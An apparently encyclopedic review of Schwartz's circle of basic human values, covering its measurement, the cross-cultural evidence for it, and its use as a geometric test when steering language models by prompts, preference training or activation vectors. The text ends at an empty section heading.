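# Schwartz's circle of basic human values as a guide for steering language models

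## Schwartz's values, their circular order, and what steering a model means

The theory of basic human values, from cross-cultural psychology, describes what people treat as important in life and how those priorities support or obstruct one another. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published it in 1992. He distinguishes ten broad values, including security, achievement and benevolence, and arranges them on a circle so that neighboring values share a motivation and values on opposite sides conflict.

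Psychologists have since used the circle to study voting, religious observance and choice of occupation, among other things. Researchers now also use it to steer large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Steering here means trying to make a model's output express one of Schwartz's values more strongly, or express the whole set of priorities of some person or culture. If models organize values in the same circular order as people do, pushing a model toward power should also move it toward achievement and away from universalism.

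### What a basic value is

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. Values differ from attitudes and norms because they apply across situations. Honesty can matter at work, in sport, with family and with strangers, whereas an attitude concerns a particular object or act.

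Survey researchers have often failed to keep this distinction. Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* gives an example. A popular four-item scale of "materialist" values asked people to choose among goals for their country, one of which was fighting rising prices. When another team replaced that item with one about creating jobs, the number of people who counted as materialist changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. The scale therefore reflected the state of the economy as well as people's values.

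Schwartz derives the ten values from three things all people must manage: their biological needs, their dealings with one another, and the survival and welfare of their groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others, because without that restraint people couldn't deal with one another smoothly or keep their groups together. Self-direction comes from a need for mastery and the demands of autonomy.

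All ten values therefore serve some human need, and power and hedonism count as values as much as benevolence does. A value is "desirable" in the sense that the person who holds it desires its goal. People differ in how they rank the values, and Schwartz describes these rankings without recommending one. Someone who wants a language model to put benevolence above power needs a reason from outside the theory.

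### The ten values in order

Going once around the circle, the values are:

- **Self-direction:** thinking for oneself and choosing one's own actions
- **Stimulation:** excitement, novelty and challenge
- **Hedonism:** pleasure for oneself
- **Achievement:** personal success by the standards of one's society
- **Power:** status, and control over people and resources
- **Security:** safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society
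- **Conformity:** restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules
- **Tradition:** respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion
- **Benevolence:** care for the people one deals with often
- **Universalism:** understanding and protection for all people and for nature

After universalism the circle returns to self-direction.

Some neighboring values on the circle are hard to tell apart. Schwartz notes in *Basic Human Values* that achievement and power both concern social esteem, but achievement is about visibly performing well, while power is about holding a dominant position. Benevolence and conformity both make people cooperative, but benevolent people cooperate out of an inner motive and conforming people do so to avoid trouble.

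Conformity and tradition are especially close because both involve putting outside expectations ahead of oneself. Conformity is deference to people one meets, such as parents, teachers or bosses, whose expectations may change, while tradition is deference to fixed customs and ideas from the past. Because of their shared broad goal, the ten-value circle places them in a single wedge, with tradition toward the rim. Schwartz (2022) attributes tradition's outer position to its stronger conflict with the values on the opposite side of the circle. The ten values therefore occupy nine wedges, which matters when assigning each value a position to use in calculations.

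Schwartz also groups the values into four higher-order categories, which form two opposing pairs. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (achievement and power) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement and shares elements of both.

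The groups alone do not explain why power sits next to security, so Schwartz also contrasts values that protect people against anxiety with values that express growth. Power and security both deal with threat, power by controlling it and security by keeping things as they are. He also contrasts values that concern a person's own outcomes, which run around the circle from self-direction to power, with values that mainly concern relations with others.

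### Why neighbors agree and opposites conflict

Almost any act serves some values and works against others. Schwartz gives the example of deciding whether to go to church on a Sunday morning. Going may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it works against hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, because the churchgoer gives up a long sleep, a trip somewhere new, or a morning with no obligations. The first four values are neighbors on the circle, and the other three sit together on the opposite side. Achievement, power and universalism, which aren't part of the example, fill the gaps between the two groups.

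A person who goes to church may still care a good deal about pleasure. The choice depends on the relative importance of all the values at stake, and here the values that favored going outweighed those that opposed it. Opposing values conflict within a single act, but Schwartz points out that people pursue both through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

This circular order can be tested. If a behavior or attitude is most positively related to one value, its relations with the other values should become steadily less positive in both directions around the circle. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, gives the example of religiosity, which relates most positively to tradition and least positively or most negatively to hedonism, with the other values in between.

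The theory fixes only the order of the values. Diagrams usually space them evenly, but Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) caution that this spacing has no theoretical meaning, and two values drawn exactly opposite each other are not necessarily the pair that conflicts most.

### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz thinks of the circle as a continuum, like a color wheel, on which one motivation shades into the next, so where to divide it is partly a matter of convenience. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues divided it more finely. They looked for distinct components in the definitions of the ten values, then checked each candidate against maps of survey answers from 344 samples in 83 countries. These maps, made by multidimensional scaling, place strongly correlated items close together. They also checked the candidates against earlier studies that had sorted the items into statistical factors.

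Five values split in two, and universalism split in three. Stimulation might have split into excitement, novelty and challenge, but its items stayed together on the maps, so it remained a single value.

The finer division is useful when the parts of a value behave differently. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the security of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal security did not predict it.

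Two of the nineteen values, *face* and *humility*, have new names. Face means protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation. It lies between power and security because the old definition of power included prestige, and defending one's prestige is also a form of security. Humility means recognizing one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things. Schwartz's earlier questionnaires used items about modesty and accepting one's lot to measure tradition, although the definition of tradition mentions neither.

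| Higher-order group | Ten values | Nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Border of openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Dominance over people; control of resources |
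| Border of self-enhancement and conservation | (between power and security) | Face |
| Conservation | Security | Personal security; societal security |
| Conservation | Conformity | Conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) |
| Conservation | Tradition | Tradition |
| Border of conservation and self-transcendence | (formerly among the tradition items) | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Caring; dependability |
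| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Concern for justice and equality; protection of nature; tolerance |

Researchers who need four scores differ in where they place the border values. Schwartz and Cieciuch placed each border value with the set of values it correlated with more highly in most of their 49 cultural groups, so hedonism went under openness to change, face under conservation, and humility under self-transcendence. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, which uses the Polish questionnaire, places face under self-enhancement and humility under conservation. Two studies' "conservation" scores may therefore be based on different items.

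### The questionnaires

In Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents report their values directly by rating 56 or 57 abstract terms, each with a brief explanation, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from 7 (of supreme importance) to 0 (not at all important), with −1 for anything opposed to their values. Respondents first pick the most and least important terms in a list and then rate the others against those two. People with little schooling find the task difficult.

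The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures people's values without ever mentioning values. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). For example, one portrait that measures self-direction describes someone who cares about coming up with new ideas and likes doing things in an original way. Respondents compare the portrait to themselves, rather than themselves to the portrait, because people who start from themselves may think of many traits that the portrait leaves out and so overlook the shared value.

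The PVQ comes in several lengths. The 21-item version, which has three items for universalism and two for each other value, is part of the European Social Survey, which has gone to households across Europe every two years since 2002. The newest version, the PVQ-RR, has three one-sentence items for each of the nineteen values. Schwartz compares the instruments on several points, including reliability, which here measures how closely the answers to the items for one value agree.

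| Instrument | Items | Values measured | Time for most respondents | Average reliability, ten values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | 10 | 10–20 minutes | .61 |
| PVQ21 | 21 | 10 | 2–5 minutes | .57 |
| PVQ40 | 40 | 10 | 4–8 minutes | .64 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 19 or 10 | 4–8 minutes | .77 |

The figures for the older instruments are low partly because Schwartz chose varied items to cover the full breadth of each value, and answers to varied items correlate less with each other.

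### Scoring and mean-centering

A respondent's raw score for a value is the average of their ratings of its items. Raw scores are hard to compare between people because some respondents rate nearly everything as important and others keep to the middle of the scale. To correct for this, analysts mean-center the scores by subtracting a respondent's average rating over all items from each of their value scores.

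Suppose a miniature questionnaire has two items for each of four values, and an invented respondent, Ana, fills it in.

| Value | Ana's ratings | Raw score | Centered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Security | 5, 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Benevolence | 6, 6 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Power | 4, 4 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

Her eight ratings average 5.0, so each centered score is the raw score minus 5.0. A second respondent, Ben, rates every item two points lower than Ana does. His average is 3.0, so his centered scores are identical to hers. They have the same value profile, meaning the same relative importance for each value, with benevolence first and power last. Comparing raw scores would wrongly suggest that Ben cares about other people as little as Ana cares about dominance, because his raw score for benevolence is 4.0, the same as hers for power.

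GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the 21-item scale, recommends centered scores for comparing people or groups and for correlating values with other variables. It recommends raw scores for mapping how the values relate to each other, because the mapping methods already correct for differences in how people use the scale.

When every value has the same number of items, the centered scores always add up to zero, so one cannot rise unless another falls. If Ana raised both her power ratings to 6 and changed nothing else, her average would rise to 5.5 and her centered benevolence score would fall from +1.0 to +0.5. Part of the conflict between values in centered data therefore comes from the centering itself, and the same is true when a model answers the questionnaire before and after steering.

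Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, cite a review of 60 studies in which centering made a large difference. Power correlated with the personality trait agreeableness at −.57 in centered data and at −.25 in raw data. They also argue that a person's average rating, which centering removes, can carry information, because someone who rates every value low may be guided less by values in general.

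### Three ways to steer a language model

A value profile is one way to write down whose preferences a model should follow. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists others, including demographic attributes and records of past feedback. The simplest way to apply a profile is to put it in an instruction. A user or developer might tell the model to answer as someone who cares about security above all. The instruction affects the text the model then writes but doesn't change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) tests how far prompts alone can steer a model toward Schwartz's values and proposes a score for how well a prompt does so. Instructions are easy to write and change, but they work only while they remain in the text the model is reading.

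Training changes the weights. One method starts with contrastive pairs, which are two answers to the same question, only one of which expresses the target value. If the question is whether to leave a steady job for a risky venture, the answer that expresses security might discuss savings and a fallback plan, while the other would leave them out. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the first answer more likely relative to the second. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) builds such pairs for each Schwartz value and combines DPO with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The effect lasts without any instruction, but each new target requires new data and a new training run.

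Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each of its layers computes as it processes text. Researchers run the model on both answers of a contrastive pair, record the activations, and subtract one set from the other. They average the differences over many pairs to get a steering vector, or value direction. Adding this vector to the activations as the model writes should make the text express the value more strongly. *Steering Geometry* (2026) applies this method to Schwartz's values and compares the arrangement of the vectors with the circle. Activation steering requires access to the model's internals, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and an operator can strengthen, weaken or remove the vector at will.

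The case for steering is that people and cultures have different priorities, so one set of defaults cannot suit everybody. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a "Silicon Valley default" with steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts a perspective that fits the situation, such as the values of one user or culture. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that a single correct specification for the whole world is not well defined where preferences diverge. It is less clear whose profile a model should follow. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) argues for cultural communities, because culture shapes shared expectations as well as individual priorities. *PLURAL* (2026) uses country averages as targets in its experiments, but warns that defaulting to the average of a user's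 country risks stereotyping, and that ignoring such averages risks flattening real differences between cultures. A model that follows a culture faithfully can also reproduce its harmful biases.

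## How well the circle holds among people

Schwartz's theory makes three claims: people everywhere recognize the same basic values, the values fall in the same circular order, and groups rank them by importance in much the same way. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people in two countries could recognize all ten values even if the circular order differed, or share the order but disagree about which values matter most. The circular order matters most for steering a language model, because it predicts which other values should rise or fall when someone changes one.

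### How correlations become a map

Schwartz (1992), in *Universals in the content and structure of values*, used data from 20 countries to study what human values are about, whether anyone could identify a comprehensive set, how far a value means the same thing to different groups, and how the values relate to one another. He analyzed these relations with multidimensional scaling, as most later researchers have done.

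The method starts by computing the correlation across people between every pair of questionnaire items. Two items correlate positively if people who rate one higher than average also tend to rate the other higher than average. A program then represents each item as a point on a flat map and moves the points until items with high correlations are close together and items with low or negative correlations are far apart.

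A simplified case shows where the circle comes from. Suppose there are only four values, each uncorrelated with its two neighbors and perfectly negatively correlated with the value opposite. A common way to turn a correlation *r* into a distance is √(2(1 − *r*)), which puts neighbors about 1.41 apart and opposites 2 apart. Those are the side and diagonal lengths of a square, whose corners lie on a circle. Real correlations are weaker and never fit a flat map exactly, so the program also reports the misfit, called stress, which is zero for a perfect map.

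Researchers then look for regions of the map that contain only the items written for one value. *Universals in the content and structure of values* reports that most individual items meant roughly the same thing in most groups, and that two dimensions organized the map, with consistent conflicts between values.

Drawing the regions takes judgment, and two people may disagree about whether a map looks like the predicted circle. The method may also favor the theory. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) cites earlier work showing that multidimensional scaling is biased toward circular arrangements. In their 2012 refinement study, Schwartz and colleagues started the program from the theorized circle, though they got very similar results from a standard start that was not based on the theory.

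### Recognizing the values

In these studies, people "recognize" a value if their answers to its items go together and stand apart from their answers to other values' items. Schwartz soon extended the evidence beyond the first 20 countries. *Are there universal aspects in the structure and contents of human values*, from 1994, summarizes 97 samples from 44 countries. *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, from 1995, uses 88 samples from 40 countries and finds 44 items with a highly consistent meaning across cultures. In the average sample, about 16% of the items did not group with the value they were supposed to measure.

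Schwartz had counted health, for example, as a security item, but it landed far from the other security items in 45% of 255 samples. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that health is probably a value of its own, whose meaning may vary considerably between cultures.

The nineteen narrower values are a harder test, because respondents have to distinguish more values. Schwartz and Cieciuch studied 49 cultural groups. The six narrow values in the self-transcendence group (including humility) were distinct in nearly all of them, and those in openness to change and conservation were distinct in more than four fifths. Results were weaker for the self-enhancement values. A model that separated achievement, dominance and control of resources met all the usual standards of fit in only 22 groups, and the researchers had to adjust it to fit the others. Answers to the three humility items were acceptably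 consistent in only four groups.

The self-enhancement model fitted worse in less developed countries. Its main fit index correlated at 0.55 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people whose lives are insecure need to look after their own interests and have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest. Development does not fully determine where the theory applies, though. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the newest questionnaire to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured all nineteen values consistently.

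It is harder to show that the list is complete. Respondents rate the values researchers give them, so good results show that people can tell those values apart, but not that the list includes every value. According to de Wet (2022), Schwartz wrote in 1994 that the question has no definitive answer, but that he could sort virtually all the items on value lists from different cultures into his ten types. He had also considered spirituality as an eleventh value but dropped it because he did not find it in every culture.

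There is good evidence that people in most of the places studied recognize the ten broad values, but the evidence for some of the finer distinctions is weaker.

### The order of the values

For twelve years, support for the circular order came from people inspecting maps by eye. *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis* (Schwartz and Boehnke, 2004) reported the first formal statistical test. Confirmatory factor analysis measures how far the data depart from a predicted pattern of correlations.

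The predicted pattern is called a quasi-circumplex. Correlations are highest between neighboring values, fall with distance until the opposite side of the circle, and then rise again. "Quasi" means the gaps between neighbors may differ in size, since the theory specifies only the order of the values. Schwartz and Boehnke found that a circle of ten unevenly spaced values described the data better than an evenly spaced one. Steinmetz and colleagues object that Schwartz and Boehnke pooled the correlations from 46 samples, so their test could not show whether the order differed between cultures. The test also used only the older Schwartz Value Survey.

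In the 2012 refinement study, Schwartz and colleagues gave a new 57-item questionnaire to 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. They dropped nine items that worked badly and mapped the rest separately for each sample. Most of the order was as predicted, but benevolence and universalism swapped places in all 15 samples. The theory puts universalism next to self-direction and benevolence next to the conservation values. On the new maps, benevolence was next to self-direction, and the protection of nature, a part of universalism, was usually next to the conservation values.

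The swap had already appeared at least partly in 58% of 112 samples that used the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, but not in studies with the Schwartz Value Survey before 2000. The researchers offer two explanations and call neither definitive. Protecting nature may have become a social norm and a response to threat, which would move it closer to conformity and security. The benevolence items had also changed. The older survey's items were about being honest, forgiving and responsible, which sound like conventional duties, while the new ones are about actively caring for people one has chosen to be close to.

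Swapping universalism and benevolence leaves the four higher-order groups where they were, because both values belong to self-transcendence. But it changes which value is next to self-direction, so a researcher who tests a language model against the circle has to decide which order to use.

Schwartz and Cieciuch then tested the order on 53,472 people, using data collected in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020. They combined the groups with equal weight into a single map, and all nineteen values fell in the expected order. By then, the expected order placed benevolence next to self-direction, as the 2012 maps had shown. The result shows that an order found in one set of data correctly predicted another, but it doesn't support the order Schwartz proposed in 1992.

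They also compared each group's own map with the combined one, after rotating it to match as closely as possible. They measured similarity with Tucker's phi, which is 1 for identical patterns, and counted anything above 0.90 as a match. All 49 groups matched on the dimension that separates personal from social concerns, and 40 matched on the dimension that separates growth from self-protection. On that second dimension, Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85, the level at which researchers usually call two patterns different.

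These figures show that most groups have a similar overall layout, but not that every group has the same order. On an evenly spaced circle of nineteen values, swapping two neighbors lowers phi by only about 0.01, so a group could have several neighbors out of order and still count as a match.

The choice of questionnaire also makes a large difference. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite a similar analysis of 53 samples of teachers who answered the Schwartz Value Survey, in which the average similarity to the overall map was only 0.525. With the newest questionnaire, the average for the same ten values was 0.953.

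### A less favorable meta-analysis

Steinmetz and colleagues, who are outside Schwartz's group, ran the most demanding test of the order. They collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. The data came from studies that used the Schwartz Value Survey or the earlier Portrait Values Questionnaires, and 95 of the tables were from the European Social Survey.

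The tables differed too much for a single analysis, so the researchers sorted them into eight clusters with similar correlations. For each cluster, they estimated each value's angle on a circle and measured how well a quasi-circumplex model fitted the data. They checked separately whether the values followed Schwartz's order, because data can fit a circle well even with the values in the wrong places. The cluster names describe only the most common features of each cluster.

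| Cluster | Correlation tables | Fit to a circle | Match to Schwartz's order | Lowest correlation between opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic European students | 36 | Unknown | Good | −1.00 |
| Eastern European, European Social Survey | 43 | Inadequate | Very bad | .11 |
| No clear profile | 36 | Inadequate | Very bad | .32 |
| Latin European and Latin American students | 47 | Acceptable | Very good | −.11 |
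| European, other surveys | 35 | Inadequate | Good | −.03 |
| German-speaking and Nordic, European Social Survey | 50 | Acceptable | Good | −.20 |
| Latin European and English-speaking, mixed ages | 54 | Very good | Good | .04 |
| English-speaking and Latin American, Schwartz Value Survey | 17 | Very good | Bad | .62 |

Three clusters, containing 151 of the 318 tables, passed on both counts, while two clusters, containing 79 tables, clearly failed. In the two that failed, the values formed two groups, one combining openness to change with self-enhancement and the other combining conservation with self-transcendence. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that people in these samples may have been expressing a single contrast between modern and traditional outlooks.

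It is hard to say who these people are. Eastern European samples dominated one of the failing clusters, but other samples from the region were in a cluster that matched Schwartz's order well. The other failing cluster included samples from every region and contained seven of the eight tables from sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers formed the clusters from the correlations themselves, so the analysis shows that the circle fits some data much better than other data, but not clearly why.

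A defender of the theory can reply that all these tables predate the newest questionnaire, which measures the values more reliably. Steinmetz and colleagues note that measurement error may have made the circle less clear in their data. The 49-group study supports this reply for Eastern Europe, where all 13 groups matched the combined map on both dimensions. It included only two groups from sub-Saharan Africa, and one of them, Ghana, was among the three worst matches.

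The last column of the table is evidence on whether opposing values trade off. In the three clusters that passed, the lowest correlations between opposites ran from −.20 to .04. In these data, then, how much someone cares about power barely predicts how they rate universalism. Steinmetz and colleagues attribute this partly to people who rate everything high or everything low, which pushes all the correlations up. That habit probably also explains the cluster in which even opposites correlated at .62.

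Mean-centering removes the habit of rating all values high or low, but it also makes the correlations more negative. For ten values that vary equally and have the same number of items, the average correlation among the centered scores must be −1/9, or about −.11. A modest negative correlation between two centered values is therefore weak evidence of a conflict. A steady fall in correlations with distance around the circle is better evidence, because centering alone gives no reason to expect it.

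### Comparing answers from different countries

Two countries' scores are comparable only if the questionnaire works the same way in both. Statisticians call this measurement invariance and test it in steps. They treat a person's answer to an item as

answer = *a* + *b* × (importance of the value) + error,

where *b* is how strongly the answer depends on the value and *a* is the item's starting level. *Configural* invariance means that the same items measure the same values in every country. *Metric* invariance means that *b* is also the same, so researchers can compare how a value relates to other things, such as age or voting. *Scalar* invariance means that *a* is the same as well, and only then can they safely compare average scores.

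Scalar invariance fails when, for example, the translation of a tradition item sounds a little more appealing in one language than in another. Speakers of that language will then score higher on tradition even if they care about it no more than anyone else.

In the 49 groups, Schwartz and Cieciuch found configural and metric invariance for every higher-order value except self-enhancement, which came close to metric invariance after adjustments. They found scalar invariance for none. For self-transcendence, a fit index (1 is perfect) fell only from .953 to .947 when they required equal *b*, but to .877 when they also required equal *a*. They had expected scalar invariance to fail with so many groups, and note that it may hold in smaller sets of countries. An earlier study found full or partial scalar invariance for ten of the nineteen values across most of the eight Westernized countries it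 covered.

The data don't firmly support saying that one country values tradition more than another unless someone has tested that comparison. This matters for anyone who wants a model to follow a country's average profile.

The samples are another weakness. Most of the 49 groups were convenience samples that researchers had recruited for their own studies. The only two sub-Saharan groups, from Ghana and South Africa, both answered in English, and the 400 Ghanaians had an average age of 23. Students made up almost two thirds of the respondents in the 2012 study. Such samples provide little evidence about older people in villages or people with little schooling.

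Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that the variety of their samples made the test stricter, because differences in age, language and method of collection should make a shared structure harder to find. That is a fair point about the differences their samples covered, but it doesn't show that the structure holds in groups that hardly appear in the data.

There is some reason to expect a less clear circle in those groups. Even with the newest questionnaire, which is easier to answer than the Schwartz Value Survey, growth values separated more clearly from self-protection values in more developed societies (a correlation of 0.48). Schwartz and Cieciuch think the societies really do differ, because development gives people more freedom to choose goals of personal growth. If they are right, a better questionnaire won't remove the difference.

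The European Social Survey has much better samples. *Bringing Values Back In* uses its representative national samples from 20 countries. But the survey's short 21-item questionnaire currently distinguishes the values less clearly than the questionnaires in studies with weaker samples. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, describe early tests in which the ten values were hard to tell apart. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers had to merge some neighboring values, leaving seven, which showed metric but not scalar invariance.

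### How groups rank the values

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared samples from 13 nations, teachers in 56 nations and students in 54, and found considerable consensus about which values matter most. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked near the top, and power and tradition near the bottom.

The 49 groups gave much the same result with a different questionnaire. The median group's centered score was +0.79 for caring, a part of benevolence, and −1.40 for dominance over people. Tradition had a median of −0.72 and varied more between groups than any other value, but even its upper quartile (−0.33) was far below the lower quartile for caring (+0.56). Differences in the middle of the ranking are small. Protection of nature and stimulation, for instance, both had medians of −0.11, so their order means little.

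Schwartz and Cieciuch hold that metric invariance is enough for comparing rankings, though not averages. This is open to some doubt, because a translation that makes a value sound more appealing also raises it in that country's ranking. Such an effect could easily reorder the middle of the list, but it would have to be very large to put power above benevolence.

Because the rankings are so alike, Schwartz and Bardi recommend comparing a group's priorities with the average of all groups. They use data from Singapore and the United States to show how this changes the interpretation. The same caution applies to language models, since a model whose profile correlates highly with Japan's may only have reproduced the ranking that most countries share.

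### Within one person

Nearly all of this evidence compares people with one another, whereas the theory is about conflicts that each person faces. A pattern across people can differ from the pattern within one person. For example, people who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they are more practiced, but any one typist makes more mistakes when speeding up. Similarly, people who care about security may also tend to care about tradition, even if coming to care more about security doesn't change how much a person cares about tradition.

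Ingwer Borg, Anat Bardi and Schwartz studied this problem in 2017 in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* They used unfolding, a relative of multidimensional scaling that puts people and values on the same map, with each person closest to the values they rate highest. If the values lie on a circle, a person near security should rate security highest, its neighbors somewhat lower, and the values on the far side lowest. Someone near the center should rate them all about equally. They found that the circle describes most individuals' ratings well, so it isn't just a product of averaging over many people.

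A person's ratings on one occasion still don't show what happens when a value becomes more or less prominent. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) has data closer to that question, from private messages. Eighteen people uploaded 79 chat histories with friends, relatives, colleagues and others. The researchers started a new conversation after any gap of more than two hours. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the participant expressed each of the ten values in each conversation, or marked that there was no evidence.

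The researchers removed differences in the participants' overall rating levels and correlated the values across 5,869 conversations. The average correlation was 0.26 for neighboring values and fell with each step around the circle, to 0.09, 0.03, −0.10 and −0.17 for opposing values. Conversations that scored high on stimulation, for example, also tended to score high on hedonism and low on conformity. Centering can't have produced these negative correlations in the way described above, because the average correlation over all 45 pairs of values is slightly positive, at about 0.04.

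A more serious concern is that the language model may have given neighboring values similar scores because it had learned that they belong together. Its instructions described it as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, and it rated all ten values at once. Part of the circle is already present in language. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used only the wording of the newest questionnaire to account for 55% of the variation in how similar the values are in human data.

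Before showing participants any results, Koo and colleagues asked them in which of two relationships they expressed a given value more. Excluding neutral answers, the participants agreed with the system 71% of the time. These questions covered the largest differences the system had found, so agreement on smaller ones may be lower. The researchers did not have people check the labels, because the chats were private and outsiders would have lacked the context. Tradition and universalism came up in only about a fifth of the conversations, which makes their place on the circle less certain.

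The values people express in a chat also depend on the topic. Two friends planning a holiday will talk about excitement and pleasure even if their priorities haven't changed. The study is a useful comparison for language models because steering is also judged by the values a text expresses.

### Changing one value

The closest human parallel to steering is an experiment that changes one value and measures the others. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), by Gregory Maio and colleagues, reports several such experiments. In the first, the researchers showed people information about value priorities to make them reconsider one set of values. When those values rose in importance, compatible values also rose, opposing values fell, and values about a quarter of the way around the circle stayed the same.

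The other experiments tested how priming a value, which means bringing it to mind without asking anyone to change their views, affects behavior. People primed with security behaved more cleanly and showed less curiosity, and people primed with self-direction did the reverse. Priming achievement made people more successful at a puzzle and less helpful to the experimenter, while priming benevolence had the opposite effects.

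These results are what the circle predicts, but the first experiment is better evidence because it measured the values themselves and didn't depend on priming. Many priming experiments from that period have failed when other researchers repeated them.

Changes outside the laboratory follow a similar pattern. For *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (2009), Bardi and colleagues questioned the same people more than once, over periods from a few months to two years. When one value became more important to a person, compatible values usually rose slightly and conflicting ones fell.

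The circle therefore has some support as an account of how values change, though from far fewer studies than support it as a map of differences between people. It predicts the direction of side effects but not their size, such as how far benevolence should fall when achievement rises by a given amount. The shifts in these studies were also small compared with those that a strong instruction or an added vector can produce in a language model.

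## How the circle becomes a numerical test of a model

The circle predicts that steering toward one value will raise its neighbors and lower the values opposite it. To test this on a model, researchers give each value an angle and each pair a predicted similarity, then compare the predictions with measurements. Some of their choices go beyond Schwartz's theory.

### From order to angles

The usual choice is to space the values evenly. Ten values are then 36 degrees apart, nineteen are about 19 degrees apart, and twenty are 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. *Steering Geometry* uses twenty values, so for two values *k* steps apart by the shorter way around,

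predicted similarity = cos(*k* × 18°).

| Steps apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted similarity | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.31 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.95 | −1 |

Hedonism, for example, should be very similar to achievement (one step away), unrelated to personal security (five steps) and opposed to humility (ten steps).

The cosine is a natural choice because the measurements are cosines too. Researchers usually compare two steering vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, and a correlation is the cosine between two lists of scores after subtracting each list's average. If a model's twenty value vectors lay evenly on a flat circle, the table would give their similarities exactly. But the vectors have thousands of dimensions and could be arranged in many other ways, so the prediction can fail.

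Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, added the twentieth value, "universalism: objectivity", to Schwartz's nineteen, and their list has become standard in language research. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies values in text, describes this value as being logical and having an objective view. Its position on the circle, between tolerance and self-direction in thought, is based on comparisons with other lists of values.

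Schwartz's nineteen-value questionnaire has no items for objectivity, so the survey evidence doesn't show where it belongs on the circle. It is still in 19 of the 190 pairs of values, and spacing the values evenly puts it directly opposite societal security. Without objectivity, none of the nineteen evenly spaced values has an exact opposite, and the lowest predicted similarity is −0.99.

### Correlating predictions with measurements

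*Steering Geometry* starts with one steering vector for each of the twenty values. It subtracts their average from each vector, scales the results to length one, and computes the cosine for every pair. It then calculates the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the 190 observed cosines and the 190 predicted ones. Pearson's correlation is high when observed similarity rises in a straight line with predicted similarity. Spearman's uses only ranks, so it is high when the order of the pairs from most to least similar matches the predicted order.

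The cosine falls steadily from 0 to 180 degrees, so ranking pairs by predicted cosine is the same as ranking them by the number of steps between them. Spearman's correlation therefore depends only on these distances, not on the cosine formula.

Even human data would not score a perfect 1. In the private chats that Koo and colleagues analyzed, the rank correlation between two values' distance on the circle and how strongly they went together was −0.54, which is equivalent to +0.54 when predicted similarity replaces distance. The best result in *Steering Geometry* is 0.51. The two figures come from different kinds of data and different numbers of values, so the comparison is only rough.

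Researchers can also use correlations from human samples as the prediction, instead of angles. Pellert and colleagues did this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Their embeddings accounted for 55% of the variation across the 171 pairs of values, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.74. This method needs no assumption about how the values are spaced around the circle, but any oddities in the human samples become part of the prediction.

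### Rotating one map onto another

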